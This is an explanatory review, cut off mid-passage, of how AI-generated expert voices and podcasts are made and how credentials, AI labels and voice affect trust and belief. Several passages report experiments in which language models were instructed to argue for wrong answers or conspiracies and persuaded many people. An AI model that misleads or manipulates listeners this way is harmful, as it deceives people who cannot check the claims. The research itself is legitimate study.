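# Synthetic Expert Voices: How AI-Generated Speech Affects Trust and Belief, and Whether Disclosure Helps

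## What a synthetic expert voice is and why it might persuade

A synthetic expert is a machine-generated speaker that listeners take, or are likely to take, for someone with special knowledge. The voice may explain a medical trial, answer an interviewer's questions about tax law or argue one side of a debate, although no human expert is speaking. Computers have read text aloud for decades. In the 2020s, large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, began to generate the words as well, and speech models began to deliver them with the timing and hesitations of human conversation.

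The best-known product of this kind is Google's Audio Overview, which turns a user's own documents into a talk between two hosts. Google launched it in September 2024 inside NotebookLM, a research tool that answers questions about files the user uploads. Google renamed the tool Gemini Notebook in July 2026 (Woodward, 2026, *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*), but most of the research uses the old name. More than 30 million people and 600,000 organisations use the tool, according to The Next Web's *Google renames NotebookLM to Gemini Notebook and expands code execution* (2026), though only some of those people will have listened to the audio.

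Such audio combines a speaker's apparent expertise, conversation between speakers, and the human voice, which communication researchers have mostly studied separately. There are decent reasons to expect each to persuade. It is much less clear how listeners respond when they learn that a machine is talking, and their response may depend on the kind of synthetic expert.

### Four kinds of synthetic expert

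A voice clone imitates a particular real person. *MoonCast* (Ju, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an openly available podcast generator that copied voices from three to ten seconds of recorded speech. A clone of a well-known cardiologist uses that person's reputation to persuade, but the cardiologist can find out and deny having said it.

When an expert is invented rather than copied from a real person, listeners have only the name, degree and employer given in the script. *Voices of Authority?!* (Hebbel-Seeger, 2026) points out that podcast listeners can usually judge accuracy only from formal cues, such as the host's titles, a university affiliation or the platform's standing. These cues are very easy to fake. The generator in *PodAgent* (2025) already writes parts for a host and guests and picks a voice for each from a ready-made pool. *AI-generated podcasts* (2025) reports that some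 of NotebookLM's rivals let users edit the transcript before the software makes the audio. Neither feature is meant for fraud, but anyone who can edit a script can give a speaker a false title such as "professor".

NotebookLM's audio programmes have two unnamed hosts who sound informed but claim no credentials. The impression of expertise comes from their fluent talk about difficult material, with some help from the marketing. Wang (2024), in *NotebookLM now lets you listen to a conversation about your sources*, promised a tool that "instantly becomes an expert" on whatever the user uploads. The user who makes a programme knows it is synthetic, but can download the file and pass it on. The next listener may hear two confident voices with no indication of where they came from, apart from a watermark that only software can detect.

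A voice agent talks with the listener. Google's *Generate Audio Overview in Gemini Notebook* describes an interactive mode for NotebookLM's hosts, in which the listener can interrupt with a spoken question and hear an answer based on the sources before the programme resumes. Europa Press' *Gemini Notebook estrena conversaciones con la IA en tiempo real* (2026) reported that Google had since added real-time spoken conversation to the tool. Voice agents need different engineering from podcasts, because most dialogue generators require the complete script before they produce any sound, which makes them unsuitable for live chat (Xie, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *FireRedTTS-2*). They probably also persuade differently, since an agent can answer an objection the listener has just raised, while a podcast's script has to anticipate it. Results from one are therefore weak evidence about the other.

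None of this determines whether the content is true. An authorised clone could read a text that the real expert had checked line by line, and two honestly labelled hosts could misreport a good paper.

### How a document becomes a two-host programme

Google has described the NotebookLM process piecemeal, mostly in interviews and posts from the autumn of 2024. Together they give a fairly clear picture.

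The process starts with the user's sources. In the Latent Space podcast episode *How NotebookLM Was Made*, product lead Raiza Martin said a notebook could hold up to 50 of them, at 500,000 words each. That is more than the language model could take in at once, so the software also has to look up relevant passages.

The next step is writing the script. In *NotebookLM’s automatically generated podcasts are surprisingly effective*, which collects what outsiders knew at the time, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes an account of the process by Steven Johnson, a writer on Google's team. According to Johnson, the system drafts an outline, revises it, writes a detailed script, critiques that script and changes it in response. Ju and colleagues also needed an intermediate step in their own generator. When they asked a language model to write a script directly from the document, the result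 was vague and left out much of the information. They now have the model first write a briefing with the main topics, key citations and explanations of technical terms, then write the script from that.

The script also assigns the speakers' roles. In MoonCast, a host controls the pace and a guest does most of the explaining. The NotebookLM engineer Usama Bin Shafqat described two AI personas with different angles on the material, each prompting the other. So the knowledgeable guest and the curious interviewer are both scripted parts, with no real difference in knowledge between them.

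At this point the text is still "sterile", in Johnson's word. A further stage adds banter, pauses, "like" and "um", which he calls disfluencies. Johnson considered this stage crucial because, in his view, nobody can listen to two robots talking to each other.

Finally, a speech model performs the script. *Pushing the frontiers of audio generation* (Borsos, Sharifi and Tagliasacchi, 2024) describes how this works at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. The model receives the dialogue with each change of speaker marked. It predicts a string of tokens, small units of compressed sound, much as a language model predicts words. Within each slice of time, the earliest tokens carry the speech sounds and the prosody (pitch, pace, stress and pauses), and the later ones add fine acoustic detail. A decoder turns the tokens back into a sound wave. The model can generate two minutes of dialogue, which requires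 more than 5,000 tokens, in under three seconds on a single chip. The developers trained it on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech, then on a much smaller set of unscripted conversations between voice actors, with the "umm"s left in.

The better-supported account is that the hesitations come partly from the audio model and partly from the text. In the Latent Space interview, Shafqat said the audio model imitates breathing, pauses and laughter, while the text carries signals about where they would make sense. Johnson also describes a separate stage for hesitations in the writing. Latent Space's written summary of the interview, however, credits only the audio model.

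Ju and colleagues tested how much a script's wording affects how spontaneous synthetic speech sounds. They took transcripts of seven real Chinese podcasts, had a language model remove the fillers and other spontaneous touches, then had it add new ones. They ran all three versions through the same speech model, and five raters scored the audio for spontaneity. The original transcripts scored 4.16, the stripped version 3.21 and the refilled version 4.03. The panel was tiny, and it rated how spontaneous the speech sounded rather than whether they would believe it. Still, the drop after stripping was large, and it came from changes to the script alone.

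Listeners take such slips as signs of a human speaker. Hebbel-Seeger reviews research in which hosts who stumble, digress or correct themselves come across as more authentic, and remarks that machine-generated podcasts lack this human quality. No one in these podcasts is actually searching for a word, but the production accounts show that engineers deliberately add slips that make it sound as if someone is.

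The finished programme may not be faithful to its source. Google's help page calls Audio Overviews "an objective reflection of your source content", but warns lower down that they may contain inaccuracies. Martin, by contrast, called the transformation "inherently editorial" and described the standard format as upbeat, even on sad topics. Willison fed in his own web pages and got back more than ten minutes of embarrassing praise. *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (2026) gives a subtler example. In a programme about "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, NotebookLM's hosts mentioned ChatGPT as part of the paper's legacy. The remark is true, but it did not come from the paper, which was published before ChatGPT existed. A listener cannot tell from the audio which remarks come from the document and which the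 model added.

The technology has changed since 2024. The Decoder's *Google expands "Audio Overviews" to 75 languages using Gemini-based audio production* reported that Google's Gemini models now generate the audio themselves, so the DeepMind description fits an earlier system. Users can now also choose a short single-speaker brief, a critique or a formal debate. The system in *VibeVoice Technical Report* (2025) produces up to 90 minutes of speech with several speakers, so length is no longer much of an obstacle either.

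### Three outcomes that studies often mix

Suppose a synthetic nutritionist tells listeners that a certain supplement prevents migraines. A researcher could measure trust in the speaker by asking listeners how knowledgeable and honest the nutritionist seemed. The researcher could measure belief in the claim by asking whether they think the supplement prevents migraines, ideally both before and after the programme. Questions about podcasts, health news or experts in general would measure trust in information more broadly.

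Trust in a speaker, belief in a claim and trust in information generally can change independently, though people often write as if they moved together. A listener can find the nutritionist pleasant and competent but still doubt the supplement, or dismiss the voice as fake but still remember the claim. Trust in information generally can fall even when nobody believes anything false, for instance if listeners hear so much about voice clones that they start to dismiss genuine recordings. This last outcome is crucial for labels, because a warning that makes people doubt true and false claims equally has not helped them tell the two apart.

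Many studies measure only trust in the speaker, because this requires just a few rating scales at the end of a recording. The results can support the conclusion that people liked or respected a synthetic host, but researchers need a separate measurement to show that the host changed anyone's mind.

### What the theories predict

Nearly all the relevant theories are older than convincing synthetic speech, so their predictions about it are extrapolations.

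The oldest modern explanation for why an expert voice might persuade is source credibility, which Carl Hovland and colleagues developed from research for the US War Department during the Second World War and later experiments at Yale. They divided credibility into expertise (whether the speaker is in a position to know) and trustworthiness (whether the speaker would tell the truth). Both depend on the audience's perception, so a false credential should work as well as a real one until somebody doubts it. Later reviews found that credible sources generally persuade more, with many exceptions, and that credibility matters most when people don't yet have an opinion on the topic. This is a concern with synthetic experts, because they are most useful on subjects the listener knows little about.

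Two dual-process models describe when such cues matter. In the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in the 1980s, people who are able and motivated to think about a message judge its arguments. People who are distracted or indifferent rely on simple cues, and "an expert said it" is a standard example. The model also predicts that opinions formed through careful thought last longer. Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model also distinguishes careful processing from rules of thumb, but allows both to operate at once. In her model, people think until they feel confident enough for their purpose, and a rule of thumb may help them reach that point sooner.

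Podcast listeners seem likely to rely on rules of thumb. Hebbel-Seeger cites German research in which people listen mostly in the background, while they exercise, commute or do housework, and notes that speech has no inline references to check. Experiment volunteers who expect questions probably listen more closely than commuters do. If the dual-process models are right, experiments may therefore understate how much apparent expertise persuades people in ordinary life.

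According to the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994, people learn over a lifetime how advertisers and campaigners operate. When they recognise an attempt to persuade them, they cope with it, often by resisting. Two hosts chatting with each other do not seem to be selling anything to the listener, who may therefore not resist. The model also implies that disclosing the use of AI has a limit, because it tells listeners how the audio was made but not who paid for the programme or what the funder wants, which is the knowledge that would normally put them on guard.

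Listeners may also come to trust a voice over time through a parasocial relationship, the term Donald Horton and Richard Wohl coined in 1956 for the one-sided sense of knowing a performer. According to the work that Hebbel-Seeger reviews, both the bond and trust grow as people listen repeatedly and as hosts reveal more about themselves. Someone who makes a new Audio Overview every morning hears much the same two hosts on every subject, and could in principle come to trust them on all of it. An experiment with one ten-minute recording cannot test whether that happens.

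The communication scholar S. Shyam Sundar described two rules of thumb that predict opposite effects of labeling a voice as AI-generated. Under the realism heuristic, people trust what resembles direct experience, so a voice should convince more than the same words in print. A label weakens this effect because listeners learn that the resemblance is manufactured. Under the machine heuristic, people assume that machines are accurate and free of bias or self-interest, so a label could raise trust. Hebbel-Seeger reports one small result consistent with such an increase.

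The sleeper effect is a delayed increase in a message's persuasiveness. Hovland's group noticed that a propaganda film had changed American soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. The usual explanation is that people discount a message from a dubious source at first, but forget their doubt, or stop connecting it with the message, before they forget the message itself. Researchers found the effect very hard to reproduce. When Kumkale and Albarracín pooled the studies in 2004, they found it mainly where both the arguments and the reason for doubt had made a strong first impression, and it was stronger when the reason for doubt came after the message. For audio, that would be a reason not to put a disclosure in the closing credits.

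| Theory | Apparent expertise | Conversation | Human-sounding audio | AI disclosure label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source credibility | Raises belief, most where listeners have no prior opinion | Helps if one speaker vouches for the other | Helps if the voice sounds competent and honest | Lowers belief if listeners now doubt the speaker's knowledge or honesty |
| Elaboration likelihood | Strong cue for inattentive listeners, weaker for careful ones | Depends on whether it holds attention or distracts | Gives cues more weight if listeners cannot easily stop and check | A quick reason to dismiss, or a prompt to think harder |
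| Heuristic-systematic | Can add to the effect of good arguments | Agreement between hosts passes for consensus | Vocal confidence becomes another shortcut | Lowers confidence, so listeners examine the claims more |
| Persuasion knowledge | Backfires if the credential looks like a sales tactic | Lowers resistance by hiding the aim | No clear prediction | Raises resistance only if listeners infer a motive |
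| Parasocial relationships | Matters less than familiarity | Makes listeners feel included | Strengthens the bond over many episodes | May weaken the bond, less so once it has formed |
| Realism heuristic | No clear prediction | Lifelike exchange raises belief | Raises belief compared with text | Lowers belief |
| Machine heuristic | Seems plausible for factual topics | No clear prediction | May weaken the effect by hiding the machine | Raises trust |
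| Sleeper effect | A credible source's advantage fades | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Lowers belief at first, then wears off |

The theories' predictions differ most in the label column, so experiments on labels are unusually informative. The expertise column is a poorer test because most of the theories that address expertise predict that it will help with at least some listeners, so a positive result does little to show which theory is right.

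### Random assignment and effect size

People who choose to listen to AI-generated podcasts differ from people who avoid them. They may be younger, keener on technology or more trusting to begin with. If they also believe more of what they hear, the podcasts may not be the reason. Researchers can deal with this problem by assigning people to groups at random, so that the groups are alike on average in everything except the treatment. Hebbel-Seeger did this with 60 people, who all heard the same AI-generated recording. One group learned that it was AI-generated, and the other believed that people had made it.

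Take an invented case with rounder numbers. A computer splits 200 listeners at random into two groups of 100, and everyone hears the same programme. One group first hears a notice that the hosts are synthetic. Afterwards all of them rate their trust in the hosts from 1 to 7. The average is 4.6 without the notice and 4.3 with it, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual ratings scatter, is 1.5 in both groups. The effect size is the difference between the averages divided by that spread:

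d = (4.6 − 4.3) / 1.5 = 0.2

Researchers usually call an effect size of 0.2 small. If you picked one listener at random from each group, the one who heard no notice would be more trusting about 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An effect of that size couldn't be detected in any single listener, but it could add up across an audience of millions.

The effect is also hard to detect. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.4 points either way, which is larger than the difference itself, so these results would be compatible with no effect. The researcher would need nearly 400 people per group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2. With 30 per group, roughly the scale of Hebbel-Seeger's study, the observed difference would have to reach about half a standard deviation to be statistically significant by the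 usual test, so a small experiment that finds no effect is weak evidence that none exists.

Random assignment does not make the volunteers typical either. Hebbel-Seeger's volunteers were highly educated and had favourable views of AI, so a difference between two groups of them may not hold for other people.

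## Experiments that vary the speaker's apparent expertise

Researchers isolate the effect of a credential by keeping the message the same and randomly varying the name or title attached to it. These experiments don't measure an expert's whole influence, because real experts usually say different things from amateurs and people mostly choose whom to listen to. The main experiments also used printed articles or typed chat, so they apply to audio only as evidence about the effect of a title, not of a voice.

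### The same article under two names

Most of this research descends from an experiment with Yale students, which Hovland and Weiss described in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951). The students read a booklet of four short articles on questions such as whether shops should keep selling antihistamines without a prescription and whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Each article ended with the name of its supposed author or publication. The submarine article was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, and the antihistamine article either to a medical journal or to a mass-market picture magazine. Hovland and Weiss wrote a version for and a version against each proposition, using nearly the same facts, so that no source was tied to one side.

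The students had given their opinions five days earlier, in what looked like an unrelated national survey. They had also rated a long list of sources, and 94% considered Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for *Pravda*. They answered the opinion questions again right after reading and, without warning, four weeks later.

Hovland and Weiss counted how many students moved towards the article's position and subtracted those who moved away. The net change was 23.0% for the credible sources and 6.6% for the others. Students learned equally well whichever source was named, with about 3.4 correct answers out of four on a factual quiz for the credible sources and about 3.3 for the others.

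Four weeks later, the gap had disappeared. Agreement with the credible sources had dropped by 10.7 percentage points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, leaving net changes of about 12% and 14%, respectively. Hovland and Weiss saw the rise as another case of the sleeper effect.

This famous result comes from a small sample, with only 61 students attending all three sessions. The effect also varied a lot by topic. On submarines, the net change was 36% for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*, but on the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine. The antihistamine article is the closest comparison to a synthetic doctor, and it changed the opinions of a net 7 of 31 readers when attributed to the more credible source and 4 of 30 when attributed to the less credible one.

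More seriously, the experiment mixes expertise with honesty. American students in 1951 probably accepted that Soviet writers could know about submarines but doubted that *Pravda* would tell them the truth. The experiment also had no anonymous version, so the results cannot show whether Oppenheimer's name increased belief or *Pravda*'s reduced it. Hovland and Weiss leaned towards the second explanation. The missing comparison matters because listeners who don't hear a fake professor would usually hear an unnamed voice rather than a source they despise.

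### What later research found

In *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), Chanthika Pornpitakpan reviewed five decades of such experiments and found that credibility usually helps persuasion but sometimes hurts it. A well-known case is when the audience already agrees, because a less credible speaker seems to prompt people to think of more supporting arguments of their own than an expert does.

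An older meta-analysis by Elizabeth Wilson and Daniel Sherrell (1993) is still a useful guide to how much the source of a message affects persuasion on average. Among studies with significant results, differences between sources explained about 9% of the variation in persuasion, or an effect size of roughly 0.6. Expertise mattered more than the other source traits they examined. The true average is probably a good deal lower, because this one leaves out studies that found no significant effect.

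It is less clear how long a credential remains persuasive. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, repeated a sleeper-effect experiment seven times with 656 people in total and never found that a distrusted source became more persuasive over time. They did find that the credible source's influence faded, at least when people were not ready to argue back. This part of the Yale result therefore seems better supported. But research that the University of Illinois described in *‘Sleeper effect’ accounts for durability of weak messages from credible sources* suggests an exception. Weak arguments from a credible source could gain influence over time, provided that the source still seemed credible. A source with a false credential would meet that condition if nobody exposed it.

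Credentials matter less to people who already have a view, and politics is the clearest example. In the 2026 paper *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise*, participants who did not know an expert's opinions gave weight to training and experience, and much less to height or ethnicity. Once the researchers revealed the expert's opinion on abortion, agreement counted more than twice as much as a relevant academic background. Participants put more trust in a mechanical engineer with little experience who agreed with them than in better-qualified people who did not. The researchers measured trust in the speaker rather than belief in a claim, but the result suggests that a synthetic professor would have trouble changing partisans' minds and more success on subjects where listeners have not taken a side.

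### An AI that people take for an expert

Conversational AI lets researchers repeat the Yale design with a speaker who can respond to the listener. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that a typed conversation with a language model could durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories, possibly because people saw the model as neutral and were therefore less defensive.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, varied the speaker's apparent expertise in a preregistered experiment, with the main analysis fixed in advance. Participants named a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject. The 955 people in the final sample rated their confidence in the belief from 0 to 100, then had a two-round chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to talk them out of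 it. The researchers told participants, at random, that they were talking to either an AI or an "expert". They separately varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style.

Confidence fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and by 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the writing style made a significant difference.

In the expert condition, 45% of people later wrote something showing they thought they had been talking to a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell whether they believed the label. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people dropped out of the expert condition than the AI condition (47.5% against 42.7%), but the result also held when the researchers assumed that everyone who dropped out had been unmoved.

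The null result does not rule out a modest effect. The paper gives a margin of error of about 2.4 points for the comparison between conspiracy theories and other beliefs. The margin for the labels should be similar, because both comparisons come from the same model and split the sample similarly. Together with the reported p-values, that makes a true difference of more than about 4 points unlikely. But the average fall was under 8 points, so the study could easily have missed a title that made the fall a quarter larger. The researchers also report a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one model predicts the data than another, of more than 500,000 against any effect of label or style. That figure compares a model containing six label and style terms with a model containing none, which penalises the larger model heavily, so it does not measure the strength of the evidence that the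 title "expert" has no effect.

Goel (2025) seemed to give a different answer in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, a Tech Policy Press article about the author's own research. Goel wrote that belief change increased when participants believed the AI was a human expert, but not when they believed it was ChatGPT. The original paper, *Artificial Influence?*, describes a preregistered study of 1,690 Americans who each held at least one false or unsupported belief. They talked with ChatGPT-4o for up to five rounds. The experimenters assigned the partner's supposed identity instead of only asking participants afterwards who they thought it was. Certainty fell in all conditions, and 29% of participants switched to the accurate belief. Goel adds that two beliefs common among Republicans, about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines, did not change.

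The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. *Artificial Influence?* compared the supposed expert and the supposed ChatGPT with a third identity, a fellow survey respondent who disagreed. The expert reduced certainty significantly more than this layperson did, and ChatGPT did not. This does not show that the expert reduced certainty more than ChatGPT did, because one comparison can fall just inside the threshold for significance and the other just outside it. Boissin and colleagues compared expert and AI directly but had no layperson. Both sets of results would fit an expert who is somewhat more persuasive than a layperson, with an AI somewhere in between. *Artificial Influence?* concludes that human experts have a "much stronger appeal", which goes further than its comparisons support.

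In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had British and American adults with negative views of COVID-19 vaccines debate a conspiracy theory with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Participants' confidence in the theory fell by 7 points when they thought they were talking to an AI and by 13 when they thought they were talking to a person (d = 0.30 for the difference). The researchers had predicted the opposite. The supposed people were a communication student, a journalist and a trainee social worker, none of whom was an authority on viruses. Participants rated the "human" as more neutral than the AI, which statistically accounted for much of the difference.

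| | Boissin and colleagues | *Artificial Influence?* | Ballot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Conspiracy theories and other unfounded claims that participants named | False or unsupported political beliefs | Conspiracy theories about COVID-19 |
| Sample | 955 members of an online panel | 1,690 Americans | 554 US and UK adults critical of COVID-19 vaccines |
| Assigned identity | AI or "expert" | ChatGPT, expert or fellow respondent | AI or human non-expert, plus a control group |
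| Result | No significant difference | Expert beat fellow respondent; ChatGPT did not | Human beat AI by about 6 points |

The COVID-19 experiment has a serious weakness. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people in the human condition who doubted that their partner was human, leaving roughly 180. They could not make the same exclusion in the AI condition, so the human condition may have had more credulous people. The researchers acknowledge this. They also suggest that opinions of AI had soured since the earlier experiment and that people are warier of machines on health. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has much evidence yet.

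Results differ for other topics. In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, a 2026 experiment on sports predictions, people felt slightly more confident in their own judgments after advice labelled as AI than after advice labelled as expert. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy arguments were about equally persuasive whatever the label. Boissin and colleagues also cite a 2023 meta-analysis that found no consistent advantage for human over AI sources. These findings suggest that a speaker's supposed identity has a small effect whose direction depends on the topic and the audience.

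### Trust in AI before the conversation starts

People who trust AI seem to be easier for it to persuade. In November 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand pooled three experiments with 2,594 participants in *Just the Facts*. Some participants discussed their conspiracy belief with an AI, while others chatted with it about something unrelated. Beforehand, everyone rated their agreement with the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of trust was associated with a reduction in belief that was 2.13 points larger on average.

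However, even among participants whose trust was one standard deviation below average, the conversation reduced belief by 10.7 points more than the unrelated chat did. Because the researchers measured trust instead of assigning it, they cannot tell whether trust itself affected how much belief fell.

Another 2026 study, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, manipulated trust directly by leading some participants to see a language model as politically biased. Those participants rated it as less persuasive (d = −0.31) and became slightly less trusting of chatbots in general (d = −0.10). This fits the interpretation of the *Pravda* result as a penalty for dishonesty. A reason to doubt a speaker's motives may well reduce their influence more than an impressive title increases it, though these experiments did not compare the two directly.

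### Do good arguments make credentials unnecessary?

Boissin and colleagues think AI persuades through the facts and evidence it supplies, so a human expert with the same material would be equally persuasive. If so, a synthetic expert's title would add little to its persuasiveness.

The best support comes from Costello and colleagues, who removed elements of the AI conversation one at a time. The standard version reduced conspiracy belief by 10.9 points, but the reduction shrank to 3.8 points when the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence, counterargument or reasoning. The model still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on analogies and appeals to feeling. Participants whose confidence had fallen mostly credited facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness.

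A message can also draw expertise from the sources it cites. Costello and colleagues also had a model rate the strategies in each conversation. Beliefs fell further where the AI rebutted specific claims and where it cited credible sources and expert consensus, with no significant difference between the two associations. These are correlations rather than randomised comparisons, but they suggest that a podcast host can borrow authority by saying "researchers at Stanford found", without posing as a professor. Listeners who check only the host's credentials would miss this use of other people's expertise.

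The conclusion may not apply to synthetic experts in general, because conspiracy believers are an unusual audience. They already hold an opinion, often know the details and can recognise whether a reply meets their objections. Research on credibility predicts that titles should matter least to these people. Titles should matter more to someone who is hearing for the first time that a supplement prevents migraines, and who has no opinion to defend and no details to compare.

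An argument can also be convincing without being true. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) bases the claim in its title on three preregistered experiments with 2,724 Americans. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a misleading article influenced readers' reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. In these studies, "facts and evidence" means whatever readers take to be facts and evidence.

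*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most revealing tests of claims that people cannot check. Participants first worked alone on 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, that people get right only about half the time. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, without looking anything up. The adviser was usually a language model that argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. For some participants it was right in all of the first four conversations, and for others it was wrong in all four. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much participants still relied on it.

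The results depended almost entirely on whether participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the third experiment, the fifth question was one the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, advisers who had always been right talked 67% of participants out of the correct answer, compared with 21% for advisers who had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier experiment without feedback used a question the participant was unsure about, and about nine in ten participants went along with the adviser whatever its record.

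People had some ability to tell right advice from wrong. In the opening conversations of the first two experiments, which covered questions participants felt very confident about, the adviser won 84% of disagreements when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. This advantage disappeared on the questions they were least sure about. So arguments help people find the truth mainly when they already have some understanding of the subject, and people usually turn to an expert because they lack that understanding.

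Jones and colleagues did not give their adviser a title, and in most of the experiments they did not say that it was an AI. Even so, in the fourth experiment, language models won agreement in 83% of conversations, compared with 65% for human participants who were also assigned answers to argue for. The models' messages were about four times as long. Long, fluent, detailed explanations probably signal expertise by themselves, which would explain why calling a fluent AI an "expert" changes so little. In the third experiment, a recommendation without an explanation persuaded 17% of participants, while conversation persuaded 42%.

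The setting somewhat exaggerates the danger. Most participants were psychology students at one university answering puzzles with nothing at stake, and the model had instructions to mislead them. Podcast listeners can pause and search. But nobody tells them after each episode which claims were wrong, and they may not learn for years, if ever, whether advice on diet or investment was right.

It is still unclear whether a title adds anything in these conditions. None of the AI experiments gave a strong credential to a speaker with weak arguments, the combination that makers of fake-doctor videos presumably rely on. The closest evidence comes from *Label Over Logic?* (2026), in which people judged online comments, some of which contained a logical fallacy. Fallacies significantly lowered readers' confidence only when the comment had no source label, and even then the drop was tiny, from 3.90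 to 3.79. The drop was not significant when the comment was labelled as human, AI or a mixture, but the test of whether labels changed the drop was not significant either, so this is weak evidence that a label distracts people from bad reasoning. A proper test would give listeners the same unfamiliar medical claim with strong or weak reasons, from a titled or untitled voice, and let only half of them look it up.

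## Experiments that vary how the speaker sounds

Researchers can test what a voice adds to a message by having some people hear it and others read the same words, or by playing the same script in different voices. Readers set their own pace and can look back, so a difference between the two groups may come from that freedom and not from the sound. Playing different voices avoids this problem, but it cannot show whether audio persuades more than text.

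### Hearing and reading the same words

Psychologists have compared speech with print since the 1930s, and the early results slightly favoured speech. In a 1934 experiment, a talk over a loudspeaker moved students' opinions more than a printed copy did, though the difference was not reliable. Chaiken (1975), in *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change*, reviewed this work and set out to explain why spoken messages seemed to persuade at least as well as printed ones, even though people usually understood print better. This was Chaiken's master's thesis, supervised by Alice Eagly, and the two published an experiment with the same design in 1976.

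Chaiken told 252 students that they were helping to evaluate a law school's training programme. Some read, some heard and some watched on video a law student's argument on behalf of a company that had cancelled its workers' Christmas bonus and did not want to compensate them. The argument had an easy version, with about 20 words per sentence, and a difficult one, which made the same points with about 30 words per sentence and rarer vocabulary, such as "wage accretion" for "wage increase". Another 47 students gave their opinions without receiving any argument. The table shows how far each other group's average opinion was from theirs, in points towards the company's side on a 15-point scale.

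| Message | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Difficult | 4.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

Audio was somewhat more persuasive than text when the message was easy to follow and much less persuasive when it was difficult. Only the difference on the difficult message was statistically significant when Chaiken compared the groups in pairs using a strict threshold.

Part of the reason is that listeners took in less, recalling an average of 2.0 of the law student's arguments, compared with 2.4 for readers. Readers had seven minutes, the length of the recording. The message was about 955 words long, so at an ordinary silent reading speed of around 240 words a minute, they had time to read most of it twice. Irritation may also have contributed, because students found the difficult message less pleasant, and those who disliked the experience changed their opinions less. Among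 those who heard or watched the argument, the disadvantage of the difficult version disappeared once Chaiken adjusted for both memory and pleasantness.

Audio does not always impair memory. In *Modality of Communication and Recall of Health-Related Information*, Corston and Colman (2008) had 108 students read a transcript of a health warning, listen to it on audiotape or watch a video of someone speaking it. Students remembered more from the transcript and the audiotape than from the video. The researchers did not measure whether students found the warning persuasive.

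Chaiken's results also show that a speaker's delivery can affect trust in the speaker without significantly changing belief in the claim. The actor who recorded the argument sounded confident in half the recordings and hesitant in the others. The confident delivery made the law student seem more expert but had no significant effect on opinions. Readers rated the law student as more expert than listeners or viewers did. The hesitant recordings account for some of that gap, but nothing in the results suggests that adding a voice made the speaker seem more knowledgeable. The reverse occurred in *An investigation of the effects of language style and communication modality*, where the medium changed how much assertive wording affected attitudes towards a recommendation, but not how much it affected ratings of the speaker.

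Software that turns documents into podcasts rewrites difficult text as easy talk, an advantage that Chaiken's audio lacked. Listeners therefore hear the kind of message on which audio did comparatively well. Comparing such a podcast with its source document tests the effect of simplification as well as the effect of sound.

### Which qualities of the speaker matter in audio

A voice may also change what people notice about a speaker. Stiff and Mongeau (2016), in *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings*, describe a 1983 study by Chaiken and Eagly in which a likable speaker was more persuasive on video than in writing, while an unlikable one was more persuasive in writing. The usual explanation is that seeing the speaker draws attention to the person, which helps only if the person makes a good impression.

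A University of Maryland dissertation, *Effects of Mode of Presentation on the Influence of Source Characteristics* (2006), compared audio with text. Female students first read a description that made the source of a mobile-phone advertisement seem likable or unlikable, or expert or inexpert. They then heard or read the advertisement. The source's likability made more difference to listeners than to readers, and the reverse was true of expertise.

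This evidence comes from only one advertisement and one group of students. But if the dissertation is right, expertise should count most in text, and the experiments on titles used printed articles and typed chat. Those experiments may therefore overstate how much a false title adds to a voice, and a pleasant manner may add more than the title does.

The effect of audio also depends on the type of message. Stiff and Mongeau cite a 2008 study by Julia Braverman in which informational messages were more persuasive in writing and personal testimonials were more persuasive in audio, perhaps because a voice conveys emotion. Stiff and Mongeau conclude that no medium has a general advantage. They reviewed the studies without calculating an average effect across them, so audio could still have a small advantage. Still, this research offers little support for the realism heuristic, which favours voice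 over print.

### The same words, read to persuade

Van Zant and Berger (2019), in *How the Voice Persuades*, avoided the difficulties of comparing media by using only recordings. In their first experiment, 24 students read a favourable review of a television aloud twice, once normally and once trying to persuade a future listener to buy it. They had a chance of winning a $50 gift card if the persuasive reading worked, but they could not change the words. Each of 713 online participants then heard one recording and rated the television on a seven-point scale.

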